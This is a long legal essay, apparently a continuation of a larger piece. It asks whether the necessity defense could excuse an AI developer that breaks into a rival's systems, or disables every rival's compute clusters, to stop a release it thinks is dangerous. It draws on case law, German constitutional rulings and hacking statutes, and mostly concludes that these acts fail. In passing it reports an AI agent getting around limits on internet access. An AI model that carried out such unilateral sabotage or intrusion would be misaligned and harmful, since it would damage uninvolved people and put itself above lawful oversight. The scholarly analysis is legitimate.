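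The trial judge had approved the operation on the theory that the surgeons would merely be withdrawing Mary's blood supply. The Court of Appeal rejected that theory because cutting into a child and clamping her artery is plainly an act, but it still approved the operation as necessary to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil.

Lord Justice Ward called the twins' case "quasi-self-defence" and compared the surgeons to someone who comes to another person's defense. Mary was not to blame, but her body was killing her sister's. Ward thought the law would permit someone to kill a six-year-old boy who was shooting at other children in a playground, even though the boy is too young to commit a crime.

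Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity and did not think that *Dudley and Stephens* ruled it out. He discussed the sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where dozens of people in the water needed to climb a rope ladder. A young man, frozen by cold or fear, blocked it for at least ten minutes. An army corporal told others to push him off, and nobody saw him again. Professor John Smith distinguished this from *Dudley and Stephens* on two grounds. Nobody had to choose a victim, because the young man's position on the ladder had settled that, and he was keeping other people from safety, whereas Parker was not.

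Ward wanted to stop anyone from citing the decision more widely, so he limited it to cases where nobody can save X without causing Y's death, where Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and where Y could never survive independently. A hospital patient whose ventilator fails during act 3 meets neither of the last two conditions, because she endangers no one and may have been recovering before the attack.

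Brooke also discussed people who are going to die in any case. If a pilotless plane is running out of fuel above a town, he thought that someone could bring it down on waste ground, because the people inside are "destined to die." A may be tempted to use this argument, but it is weaker for the hospital's patients. They would die in a catastrophe that kills everyone, but if the chance of catastrophe is only 2 percent, B's system would very probably never have hurt them. Mary's doctors had firm grounds for expecting her to die.

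### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar case and refused to justify killing the passengers on the ground that they would soon die anyway. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if its hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people who flew often challenged the law, and the court struck it down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

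Part of the decision concerned the limits on using the army inside Germany, but the more famous part concerned human dignity, which the German constitution treats as inviolable. According to the court, the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless, and a government that shoots them down to save others treats them as objects, just as the hijackers do. The state therefore may not weigh their lives against the lives of people on the ground, however many there are.

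The government's defenders had offered several ways around this, and the court rejected them all:

- Passengers do not consent to be shot down by boarding a plane. The court called that idea an "entirely preposterous fiction."
- They keep their full right to life even if they have only minutes left, and nobody on the ground can be sure of that anyway.
- They do not become part of the weapon because somebody has locked them inside it.
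- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The court also gave weight to how little anyone would know about the situation on board. An association of pilots testified that interceptor crews can learn only vague facts about it, even in good weather. The cabin crew may have trouble communicating with the cockpit, or the cockpit with the ground, and the situation can change in seconds, so the minister would usually be acting on suspicion.

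The court's dignity argument is questionable where it says that the passengers would be killed "as a means to save others." Their deaths would save nobody, since destroying the plane would protect the people on the ground just as well if every passenger had a parachute. A critic could also say that the government treats the people on the ground as worth less if it lets them die for the sake of passengers who will die with them. The court's best answer is that letting someone else kill is not the same as killing, and that the government can almost never be as certain of the outcome as the critic assumes.

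One of the two questions the court left open was whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the community and its legal order. This is the part of the judgment closest to A's situation, but the two are not very similar. B is a company that wants to sell a product, and even if the state may ask citizens for this sacrifice in such an emergency, a company may not.

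The other question was what should happen in a criminal court to a minister or pilot who shot the plane down anyway. The legislature cannot declare the killing lawful, so it is hard to see how section 34 of the Criminal Code could justify it. Section 35 would excuse the pilot only if someone close to him was in danger. Some German scholars would give him an unwritten excuse, arguing that nobody could fairly blame him. He would then avoid conviction, but the law would still not permit other pilots to do the same.

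### Destroying the danger itself

The same court did not object in principle to shooting down a plane that was empty or carried only the attackers. The distinction is between whatever causes a danger and whatever happens to be in the way, and German property law also makes it.

Under section 228 of the German Civil Code, a father may injure or kill a neighbor's dog that is attacking his child. The section covers defensive necessity, in which a person damages a thing to avert a danger that the thing itself presents. The damage must be necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. If the father instead pulls a post out of another neighbor's fence to beat off the dog, he damages something that has no part in the danger. Section 904 covers this second case, called aggressive necessity. It permits the damage only if the threatened harm is disproportionately *greater* than the damage, and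 it gives the fence's owner a claim to compensation.

In a defensive case, then, the owner of the dangerous thing has to accept a loss that may be somewhat larger than the harm averted. Suppose B's system has an 8 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and act 3 would remove that chance but destroy property worth $10 billion. The expected saving is $8 billion, so act 3 fails a simple balancing test. A could still argue under section 228 that the loss is not out of proportion, but it would have no argument under section 904.

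It is fairly natural to call B's system the source of the danger. A lawyer for B would say that the system is harmless until B's directors release it, so the danger comes from their decision. But a vicious dog in a locked kennel is still the source of the danger if its owner has announced that he will open the gate in thirty days. A more technical difficulty is that the German Civil Code counts only physical objects as things. A would have to rely on the servers that hold the system, or ask a court to extend the section to software by analogy.

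Suppose that B rents space in a data center where a hospital keeps its patient records. If A corrupts only B's system, it damages the source of the danger. If A cuts the power to the building, it also damages the hospital's equipment, which has no part in the danger, so A needs the much stronger justification. Neither section lets A injure a patient, since both are about property. A would need a different justification for that, and the twins case and the aviation ruling suggest that it would not have one in England or Germany.

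### B's staff

People who work for B are harder to classify than its servers. The German court thought that the state may use lethal force against hijackers because they started the attack and can stop it at any moment by turning the plane away. B's directors have similar control, because they can cancel the release on any of the thirty days. If they know that the system is deadly, they are liable to defensive harm. If they made an honest mistake, their liability depends, as it did for B as a whole, on whether liability requires blame.

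The night-shift technician who replaces failed disks has no control over the release, and he may never have seen a safety report. He contributes to it in the sense that the servers would eventually stop without him, but so does the company that supplies the electricity. If he were liable, almost everyone who does business with B would be a legitimate target. Ward's playground example does not apply to him either, because the boy in it, though innocent, is the one firing the gun.

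Even a person who is liable to be harmed keeps his protection against unnecessary harm. A's plan to disable a computer doesn't require hurting a director, so the director's liability hardly helps A. Liability would matter if a guard physically stopped A's engineer and the engineer hit him. But the guard is defending what he has every reason to think is ordinary property, and it is hard to see what he has done to lose his right not to be hit.

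The German statute also required the air force to try to warn and divert the plane before firing, and the court noted that an innocent crew could use those warnings to show it meant no harm. B should have the same chance to show that its system is safe, and a surprise attack would not give it one.

### Deaths that A foresees but does not want

In Act 3, A does not aim at anyone's death. His plan would still succeed if the hospital switched to a backup in time and every patient lived, whereas Dudley and Stephens needed Parker's body. Many philosophers think this difference matters, and that a person may sometimes cause a death as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Doctors rely on a related idea, the doctrine of double effect, when they give a dying patient enough morphine to control her pain even though it may shorten her life.

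A's motives count for less in criminal law. Brooke gave the example of a man who blows up an airliner to collect insurance on the cargo. He would be delighted if the crew survived, but English law can treat him as intending their deaths because he knows they are virtually certain. For the same reason, Brooke thought the surgeons would intend to kill Mary, so they needed a justification rather than a denial of intent. He refused to apply double effect because the operation would do Mary no good. According to the court's headnote, however, it was inappropriate to treat foresight of her death as criminal intent in such unusual circumstances. The Model Penal Code is close to Brooke's view. Under the Code, someone who is practically certain that his act will kill has killed knowingly, which is enough for murder.

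If A thinks there is a small chance that a patient will die, it has taken a risk, and prosecutors would have to consider a charge based on recklessness. A court could then weigh that risk against the danger A was trying to avert, as it does when an ambulance driver speeds through a red light. If A knows that the hospital's ventilators run through B's data center and have no backup, it is like the man with the cargo insurance. A therefore has a good reason to find out what else runs there, though the more it learns, the harder it is to call the deaths accidents.

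Act 4 is worse in this respect because of its size. A disables every rival's clusters around the world. If hospitals, emergency services and water companies depend on those clusters, and A keeps them disabled for years, it is practically certain that some people will die. A may be unable to name any of them in advance, just as a man who fires into a crowd cannot say whom he will hit.

### Why act 4 has to burden the uninvolved

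With enough care, A might carry out act 3 without hurting anyone outside B. It could attack only the copies of B's system and wait for a night when the hospital was running on its own machines. Act 4 would be aggressive necessity however careful A was, because most of the rivals whose clusters it would disable have no dangerous system. If A gave hospitals six months' notice to move their records, the rivals could use that time to move or hide their chips.

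The harm to these companies is also part of the plan, unlike the patients' deaths. A disables a harmless cluster because its owner might use it for something dangerous later, and act 4 fails if the owner gets it back. The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth, whom Brooke quoted in the Court of Appeal, warned that the Model Penal Code's lack of an imminence requirement could encourage citizens to justify "all manner of conduct by reference to overall good effects." Ashworth was still willing to consider a narrow exception for an urgent choice between a smaller and a larger number of lives. Act 3 might be such a choice on the last night before a release. Act 4 permanently takes harmless property from companies all over the world, which is much closer to the conduct he warned about.

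## No legal alternative, and danger the actor helped create

If the hiker's phone works and a ranger can bring her down the mountain in twenty minutes, she has a legal alternative to breaking the lock. Courts also require that her act be likely to avert the harm, which it would not be if the cabin had no roof. Many courts ask, too, whether she is to blame for the emergency, as she might be if she had thrown away her tent to save weight.

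### The tax office in Tucson

On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and stayed after a federal officer repeatedly told them to leave. A judge tried Gregory Schoon and two others without a jury. He accepted that they had acted purely out of humanitarian concern, but he ruled out a necessity defense and convicted them.

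The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Schoon* (1991). Judge Boochever's opinion held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. Schoon, for example, was not protesting the rules about behavior in tax offices. Judge Boochever could have ruled more narrowly that these defendants had failed to make their case.

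Boochever gave a reason under each of three elements of the defense:

- **Harm.** The protesters wanted to end a government policy, and a policy that Congress has validly adopted is not a harm the law recognizes. He thought its effects in El Salvador were not concrete enough to count either.
- **Effect.** A prisoner who runs from a burning cell saves himself by running. Blocking a tax office saves nobody in El Salvador unless Congress then changes its mind, and the protesters do not control Congress.
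- **Alternatives.** Congress can always change a policy, so lobbying is always a legal alternative, however unlikely it is to work.

The point about effect is the strongest. It is hard to accept that killings in El Salvador were too abstract to count as a harm. The point about alternatives seems to conflict with Boochever's own remark that nobody would ask a prisoner to wait in a burning jail because someone might conceivably rescue him. Judge Fernandez agreed that Schoon should lose but thought the circuit's earlier decisions did not allow such a broad rule.

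### The railroad tracks in Spokane

The Reverend George Taylor worried that trains carrying coal and oil through Spokane, Washington, would derail and that their cargo would worsen climate change. He had written to members of Congress, visited government offices, delivered petitions, testified about railroad safety and worked on a local ballot initiative. In September 2016 he organized a protest on the tracks. He chose a time when no trains were due, told the railroad in advance, and held up the train yard for 45 minutes. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train.

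A state appeals court refused a defendant the necessity defense because there "are always reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying constitutional laws." The Supreme Court of Washington reversed that ruling in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). Justice Owens gave the example of a hiker who breaks into a cabin during a snowstorm. The trespass law is constitutional, but nobody would deny the hiker a defense on the ground that she could have lobbied beforehand for an exemption for snowstorms.

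Under Owens's test, the question of alternatives goes to the jury if the defendant offers evidence that he tried the lawful course, that he had no time to try it, or that a history of failed attempts shows it was useless. Taylor had such a history, so a jury could hear his defense, but the court did not decide that he should win.

Owens is right that a method that keeps failing is not much of an alternative. However, she also held that Taylor did not have to show that his protest had reduced any harm, only that he was trying to reduce it. This holds lawful methods to a stricter standard than the crime. A defendant could dismiss ten years of letters because the trains kept running, yet rely on a 45-minute blockade that didn't stop them for good either. Taylor did at least have an expert who testified that civil disobedience can succeed when other methods have failed. Under a fairer test, the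 lawful course would be unreasonable only if the crime was much more likely to work.

### Why act 3 is not a protest

Boochever did not rule out the necessity defense for direct disobedience. He imagined a city ordinance requiring officials to put a suspected carcinogen in the drinking water, and protesters who physically block the delivery. Their own act would prevent a particular harm, and he declined to say that they would always have a legal alternative.

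Act 3 is much closer to blocking that delivery than to splashing paint in a tax office. A objects to a product that B is about to release, not to a policy of Congress. If the intrusion works, B has nothing to release on day thirty, and A doesn't have to persuade anyone else. The argument that A could lobby instead is also weak, since Congress is unlikely to pass a statute about B's system within a month.

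The reasoning in *Schoon* threatens the defense more for act 1, the leak, than for the $10 billion break-in, because the leak relies on somebody else to step in. It would be strange if the defense could cover the break-in but not the leak, which does far less damage. A court can avoid this result by returning to the motorist who drives without proper lights to summon help for a fire. He also depends on other people, and he is a standard example of someone the defense protects. The relevant question is how likely those people are to respond. Firefighters usually come when somebody reports a fire, whereas Congress does not usually change its foreign policy because somebody has blocked a tax office.

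Act 4 strikes its targets as directly as act 3 does, but it fits badly with Boochever's account of why the defense exists. He describes necessity as letting a person act as an individual legislature and make a one-time exception that the real legislature would have made. A permanent ban on large-scale AI work by everyone except A is a new and very broad rule rather than an exception to an existing one.

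### What A could lawfully do in 2026

A has at least five lawful courses during its thirty days:

- It can stop its own work on similar systems.
- It can show B the evidence privately, and offer to pause its own work so that B would not lose ground by waiting.
- It can publish its own evidence, such as tests in which its own models show the flaw that it fears in B's.
- It can take its case to a regulator or ask a judge for an emergency order.
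- If B offers its models in the European Union, it can go to the European Commission.

Large AI companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. So A cannot claim that competition makes stopping impossible, even for a leading developer. These examples are weaker evidence of whether B would stop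 because a competitor asked it to, since OpenAI was reacting to what its own agents had done.

The European route comes closest to a lawful version of act 3. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that since August 2, 2026, officials can demand information about the most advanced models and access to test them, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. They can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of these models, so officials may already have heard of B's system. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

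### Slow, voluntary or closed

A would reply that none of this will stop B by day thirty, and some of the evidence supports A. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that even before ordering a developer to act, officials may open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. This process is reasonable for supervising an industry over several years but awkward for dealing with a release next month. A recall would do little once copies had spread, and a fine might not deter directors who honestly believe their system is safe. B could also release the system only outside the EU.

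An American judge can act within days in an emergency, but A would first have to show that it is entitled to sue, which in federal court requires a direct, concrete injury. Boochever mentioned this rule because he suspected protesters of using necessity as a "back door" around it. B's lawyers would argue that A has no more at stake than anyone else on Earth. A judge might accept that argument, even though A claims that everyone, including A, will die.

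A may still have had a legal alternative. It needed only a delay, which is much easier to get than a final ruling that B's system is dangerous. B's directors might have postponed the launch if the Commission had merely started asking questions, or if their own engineers had read A's evidence and wanted another month of tests.

Two Washington cases that Owens discusses show how A could lose on this point even under her fairly generous test. In *State v. Parker*, a man who feared for his life after a shooting had no defense because he had never contacted the police or shown that doing so would have been futile. In *State v. Jeffrey*, the defendant did telephone the police, and the court thought the call was an adequate alternative, so it was unreasonable to break the law as well. If A attacks on the first day, its case resembles *Parker*. If it emails the Commission on day 28 and attacks on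 day 29, it has technically tried the lawful course, but a jury could well think it left too little time for an answer. A's case would be strongest if it tried every lawful course on the first day and kept pressing until nearly the last.

The other acts have different alternatives. Before publishing B's confidential evidence, A could give it privately to officials with the power to demand the rest. Before destroying its own model in breach of a court order, A could ask the judge to change the order, and it is hard to imagine a good reason not to try. Act 4 has no thirty-day deadline, so A would have to explain why it could not spend the next year campaigning for a law.

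### Whether stopping B would avert the danger

In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the first developers of AGI must use it to stop everyone else. He published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky still thinks that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. But he argues that unlawful violence against an executive, a researcher or a company cannot prevent this, because others would continue the work. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later.

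He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer. Whether the parent is 10 percent or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis makes no difference, since killing puppies does not cure cancer. In terms of the expected-harm test, he is saying that *p* may be very high, but *q* is just as high, so the act achieves nothing.

Yudkowsky writes about violence, but his argument about replacement also applies to the computer intrusion in act 3, because it does not depend on the method. How much the argument weakens A's defense depends on what harm A claims to be preventing. If A claims only that B's particular system has a deadly flaw that other companies would avoid, disabling that system averts the harm. The tenant who shuts off the gas has prevented an explosion even if the building burns down in some other way next year. If A fears that any sufficiently advanced system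 will kill everyone, act 3 only postpones the catastrophe until the next company catches up.

A commenter on the post replies that delay is worthwhile, because closing Google's AI laboratory might give the world months in which to pass laws or make systems safer. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose B's system has a 2 percent chance of killing 8 billion people, and another company would release an equally dangerous one a year later. If act 3 prevents the first release and changes nothing else, everyone gains an extra year in the 2 percent of cases where they would have died. That is an expected gain of 160 million years of life, comparable to saving 4 million people who each had 40 years left.

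So the replacement argument doesn't defeat act 3 on a simple balancing of harms, but it makes A's case much more fragile. The benefit now depends entirely on what people do with the extra year, and an attack could easily spoil that year. Another commenter points out that political violence makes it harder to build coalitions for a worldwide agreement. A company caught sabotaging its competitor would probably do similar damage, because lawmakers who might have listened to A's warnings would be investigating A instead.

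Act 4 is supposed to solve the replacement problem by stopping everybody. Yudkowsky wants everybody stopped too, but by a treaty that gathers the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision, with governments ready to enforce it. He argues that the force has to be universal, reliable, and predictable enough that people can avoid it by obeying the rules. A private company would find it very hard to use force that way. One commenter notes that anyone who tries to stop AI by force without a government's backing would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, among others. A might be able to knock out the clusters once, but would then have to keep them disabled against states that wanted them back. Unless A can explain how it would do that, act 4 also fails the requirement that the act be likely to work.

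### The camper and the firebreak

Robinson's *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985) describes a camper whose defective muffler throws off a spark and starts a forest fire. To save a town, he burns a farmer's field as a firebreak. Anyone else who burned that field would have a necessity defense, and the question is whether the camper loses his because he started the fire.

Suppose a camper's defective muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and he burns a field to protect the town. Colorado's statute at the time required that the emergency arise "through no conduct of the actor," so he would lose the necessity defense even if the defect was impossible to detect. New York and Delaware took the defense away only if he was at fault. Paul Robinson objects that this treats a careless camper the same as an arsonist, and can convict both of deliberately burning the field.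 He also finds it unclear what the camper has to be at fault about. The camper might be careless in driving with a bad muffler without being careless about the chance that it would start a forest fire and force him to burn a field to protect a town.

The Model Penal Code lets prosecutors bring only charges that match the defendant's earlier recklessness or negligence, which avoids the first problem but not the second. Robinson reads it as letting a man who started the fire on purpose keep the whole defense, an odd gap that arises because the text mentions only recklessness and negligence.

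His own solution is to judge the two acts separately. The camper keeps his defense for burning the field, but prosecutors can charge him for starting the fire. If the camper started it to create an excuse for burning his enemy's farm, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the farm. If he knew only that he might have to burn a field, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it. If he was not even negligent about that risk, he is guilty only of whatever offense he committed by starting the fire.

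Robinson's argument for keeping the defense is practical. Once the forest is burning, everybody should want the field burned, whoever started the fire. Taking away the defense gives the camper a reason to drive off and let the town burn. It could also give the farmer a right to stop him. And two people setting fire to the same field side by side would get different verdicts if only one of them had started the forest fire.

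Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One’s Defense*, agrees that the law should assess a person's blame separately each time he acts, and thinks this leaves no theoretical puzzle. He thinks the Code is close to right. Most legal theorists take a similar view, according to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, but the predominant approach in the law is to deny the defense to people with "unclean hands."

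### A developer that joined the race

A builds advanced AI too. Suppose A published a training method that B then used, and that B is hurrying because A is close behind. Under the strictest rule, such as Colorado's in 1985, A probably loses the defense for all four acts. In California, A loses it if A contributed substantially to the emergency, so its lawyers would have to argue that its contribution wasn't substantial.

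They might borrow Yudkowsky's argument about replacement, but it would make act 3 harder to defend. He remarks that AI researchers tell themselves somebody else would do the work if they quit, and he concedes that this is true, "whether or not you consider it an excuse." If so, B's dangerous system would exist even if nobody had founded A, and A has contributed little. But if companies are so easy to replace that A's work made no difference, another company will soon replace B, and disabling B's system makes little difference either. A could say that its general research was replaceable while B's flawed system is unique, though it would need evidence for both claims.

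The strongest objection to barring A from the defense is that other people would suffer for A's past conduct. If B's system really is about to kill everyone and A is the only company able to stop it, a rule that discourages A from acting would endanger everyone. It would also produce Robinson's odd pair of verdicts. If an outside security firm with no part in the race broke into B's computers alongside A, the firm could be acquitted while A was convicted for typing the same commands.

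That objection is convincing against an automatic bar, but less so as a reason to let A off entirely, because Robinson's solution protects the world equally well. A could keep its defense for act 3 and still be prosecuted for helping to create the danger. It would be difficult to find a charge, however, because publishing a training method or competing hard with B is usually not a crime, whereas starting a forest fire often is. Under Robinson's principle, prosecutors would also have to show that when A joined the race, it was at least careless about the chance that it would end up attacking a competitor. Few companies have ever considered that chance. Fletcher suggested a compromise that would suit A's case better, in which a person at fault for the emergency keeps the defense but has to pay for the damage.

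A's past also affects what counts as a legal alternative, because a company that has been adding to a danger can stop without anyone's permission. If A keeps training its own system at full speed during the thirty days, a jury may doubt that A believes its own claims about B's system. This would hurt A's defense even in a state that ignores antecedent fault.

Act 2 is the clearest case against automatically denying the defense to anyone who contributed to the emergency. If B's system cannot run without A's model, then A built part of the danger and may also be the only company able to remove that part. An automatic bar would deny A the defense because A built it.

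The opposite case is a company that joined the race in order to carry out a pivotal act. Suppose A's founders wrote in their first business plan that they would build the most powerful system and then use it to shut down everyone else's. They look like the man who sets a forest fire so that he can burn his enemy's farm. The founders would reply that the race was already under way and that they had only built the means to stop it. That answer works if A did nothing to speed up its rivals. If its products and published research drove them to move faster, A helped increase the danger while planning to shut down their systems, and on Robinson's principle prosecutors could charge it with an intentional offense for the shutdown.

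## When the legislature has already chosen, and the case of computer intrusion

Under legislative preclusion, A could lose its necessity defense because lawmakers had already settled the conflict of values, even if it had waited until the last night, exhausted every lawful course, and proved that the danger was real.

The hiker has a defense because the lawmakers who banned trespass did not have blizzards in mind. A court that acquits her fills a gap in their statute. But suppose lawmakers respond to an outbreak of disease by making it a crime to enter a mountain cabin for any reason, including shelter from a storm. A hiker who then breaks in is asking the court to overrule them. She might be right that they chose badly, but a jury has no better claim than an elected legislature to make the rule for everyone, and the next jury might decide the opposite.

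Lawmakers are seldom that explicit, so judges usually have to infer from the rest of a statute whether it leaves room for the defense.

### The marijuana cooperative

In 1996, California's voters allowed seriously ill patients to use marijuana on a doctor's recommendation. A nonprofit cooperative in Oakland distributed it to them, although federal law still prohibited this. The federal government obtained an injunction in 1998, and the cooperative openly disobeyed it. In the contempt proceedings, the cooperative argued that its patients needed the drug and that nothing else relieved their pain. A federal appeals court accepted medical necessity as a possible defense.

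All eight justices who took part in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) rejected a medical necessity defense for distributing marijuana. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for five of them that necessity always fails when the legislature has made a "determination of values." Congress had put marijuana in the most restricted class of drugs, described it as having no accepted medical use, and made a single exception, for government-approved research projects. Thomas thought this choice was clear even though Congress had not mentioned necessity.

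More broadly, Thomas called it an "open question" whether federal courts can ever recognize a necessity defense that Congress has not enacted, since federal crimes come from statutes rather than common law. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the other three, called this passage "pure dictum," meaning the Court did not need it to decide the case. He cited *United States v. Bailey* (1980), in which the Court set a condition that escaped prisoners must meet before they can argue duress or necessity. Thomas answered that nobody in *Bailey* had argued that the escape statute might exclude the defense altogether.

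Lower court practice supports Stevens's view, from the *William Gray* case in 1810 to the Ninth Circuit's current model instruction. But if A faced a federal charge, A's lawyers might have to persuade a judge that the defense exists before arguing that it covers A.

The decision also bears on act 2, because the cooperative, like A, had disobeyed a court order. The Supreme Court held that a judge has discretion over whether to issue an injunction, but may not use it to override a choice Congress has made. If a judge has ordered A to keep its model as evidence in a lawsuit, Congress may have made no such choice, and A could ask the judge to consider the public danger. A would then be in a better position than the cooperative was, which is another reason for it to ask before it destroys anything.

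### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

Acts 3 and 4 would most likely violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. The statute's basic rule prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, or using authorized access to reach something off limits. Specific offenses add elements such as obtaining information or causing damage. Attempt and conspiracy are also crimes, so A's directors could be guilty even if their engineer never got past B's security. According to the Congressional Research Service, maximum penalties run from a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage to a computer causes a death. If act 3 cut off a hospital's ventilators and a patient died, the maximum could be life. B could also sue for its losses.

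One subsection of the U.S. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by federal, state and local law enforcement and by federal intelligence agencies, but it does not list private companies.

A prosecutor would compare this exemption with the one for marijuana research and argue that Congress considered who should be free to break into computers for good reasons, named the police and the intelligence agencies, and left out everyone else. The comparison is reasonable, but in the drug statute Congress had also rejected the benefit that the cooperative claimed. The hacking statute contains no comparable finding about whether an intrusion might save lives. Exempting officials also does not usually deprive other people of their ordinary defenses. Traffic laws let ambulances run red lights, and few people would infer that a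 father driving a bleeding child to the hospital can never plead necessity.

### The argument over hacking back

Lawyers have argued about defenses to this statute mainly in discussing "hacking back," in which the victim of an intrusion breaks into the intruder's computer to identify him, recover stolen data or stop the attack. Baker, Kerr and Volokh set out the main positions in *The Hackback Debate*, a collection of their blog posts.

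Stewart Baker, a former official at the National Security Agency, notes that Congress did not define "authorization." He argues that victims have a right to follow their stolen data, so their access to the thief's computer may be authorized even though the thief objects. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, so Baker thinks a prosecution of the victim would fail.

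Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer crimes prosecutor, replies that the owner of a computer decides who may use it, just as a landowner decides who may enter. If your neighbor has your baseball glove, you can't authorize yourself to search his house. Kerr adds that on Baker's theory, a victim could declare the hacker an unauthorized user of the hacker's own machine. He suggests that Baker is really arguing necessity, the defense a rescuer has to plead when he enters someone's land. Baker answers that necessity is controversial in federal law at best, and "at worst, in fact, it doesn't exist."

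Kerr is right about authorization, and his point matters more for A than for the hacking victims Baker defended. B has taken no data from A, so A has no stolen data to follow. Even Baker defended only tracing intruders and gathering information. He thought it would be "dumb" to wreck the attacker's system, and A wants to wreck B's.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues instead that federal courts already recognize defenses that Congress never wrote down. The federal assault statute has no exception for self-defense, for example, but people may still defend themselves. Volokh thinks the same is true of defense of property, and that courts could apply it to computers by analogy. He also mentions section 3.10 of the Model Penal Code, which allows an intrusion on property if tort law would give the intruder a privilege, unless the legislature plainly meant to exclude that defense.

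Kerr answers by citing *Dixon v. United States* (2006), in which the Supreme Court asked what Congress "may have contemplated" about a duress defense to the particular offense. It is hard to imagine Congress banning homicide without expecting people to plead self-defense, but he doubts that anyone in Congress in 1986 had heard of hacking back. He found only about thirty federal criminal cases that discussed defense of property, almost all about physical assaults. Volokh replies that legislators often don't think about defenses, and that courts keep general defenses for situations nobody foresaw.

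Volokh's reply is a persuasive account of why such defenses exist, and it is A's best answer to the argument from the list of exempt agencies. But defense of property would not help A, because B is not attacking A's computers. A would have to extend Volokh's reasoning to necessity, the one defense that Thomas singled out for doubt. Kerr remarked at the time that there were no cases yet and that he and Volokh were both guessing about what judges would do. Since then, no court appears to have accepted necessity or defense of property as an answer to a charge under the statute.

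Kerr's practical objections partly apply to A. He worries that victims will hit the wrong target, since hackers can route an attack through an innocent company's machines. A knows who B is, so it is unlikely to make that mistake. But Kerr also describes a troublemaker who disguises an attack so that one business retaliates against another, which then strikes back. Someone who wanted to ruin B could similarly forge a test result to get A to act against B.

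### Bills and a presidential memorandum

Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema tried to settle the question with the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017), which would have given a defense to people responding to intrusions into their own computers. The findings in a later version (Congress, 2019) would have reserved these techniques for qualified defenders with "a high degree of confidence in attribution," and urged extreme caution about affecting other people's computers or starting an escalating series of attacks. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.4036 in Other Congresses* lists that version's referral to a House subcommittee as its last action.

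The bill's failure is weak evidence that Congress wants private hacking to remain a crime, because most bills die without a vote on their merits. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019) predicted that the committee would probably ignore the bill because none of the seventeen cosponsors were committee members. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* complains that Congress has revised the ban on unauthorized access five times without deciding whether a victim may interrupt a theft in progress. One could call that a gap, but five revisions without an exemption may also mean that Congress is content without one. The bill would not have covered A anyway, since B has not broken into A's computers.

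On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to create a program that would let companies disrupt foreign criminal groups by hacking, but only on the federal government's behalf. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that participating companies will work under contract, get federal approval for each operation, and post a bond or escrow of at least $1 million. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop at once.

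KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) points out that the memorandum does not change the hacking statute. Cooley thinks it is unclear how far the law enforcement exemption covers companies acting for the government, and warns that a federal contract gives no immunity from other countries' hacking laws. If a supervised contractor cannot be sure of the exemption, A has no realistic claim to it. The warning about foreign law applies more strongly to act 4, which targets computing clusters around the world without any government's approval.

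Senator Mike Lee has proposed going further by reviving letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships attack enemy vessels. According to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, his bill would still require a license from the president or a designated official and would bar license holders from operating against any American citizen or entity. If B is an American company, A's intrusion would still be illegal under this bill.

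### BrickerBot and the FBI

In November 2016, an anonymous programmer who used the name Janit0r began what he called "Internet Chemotherapy." Criminals were taking over poorly secured devices, such as home routers, and using them to attack other people. His program, BrickerBot, broke into these devices first. By his account in Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, it tried to secure each device without damaging it and, if that failed, disabled it, sometimes permanently. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* reports that he later claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices.

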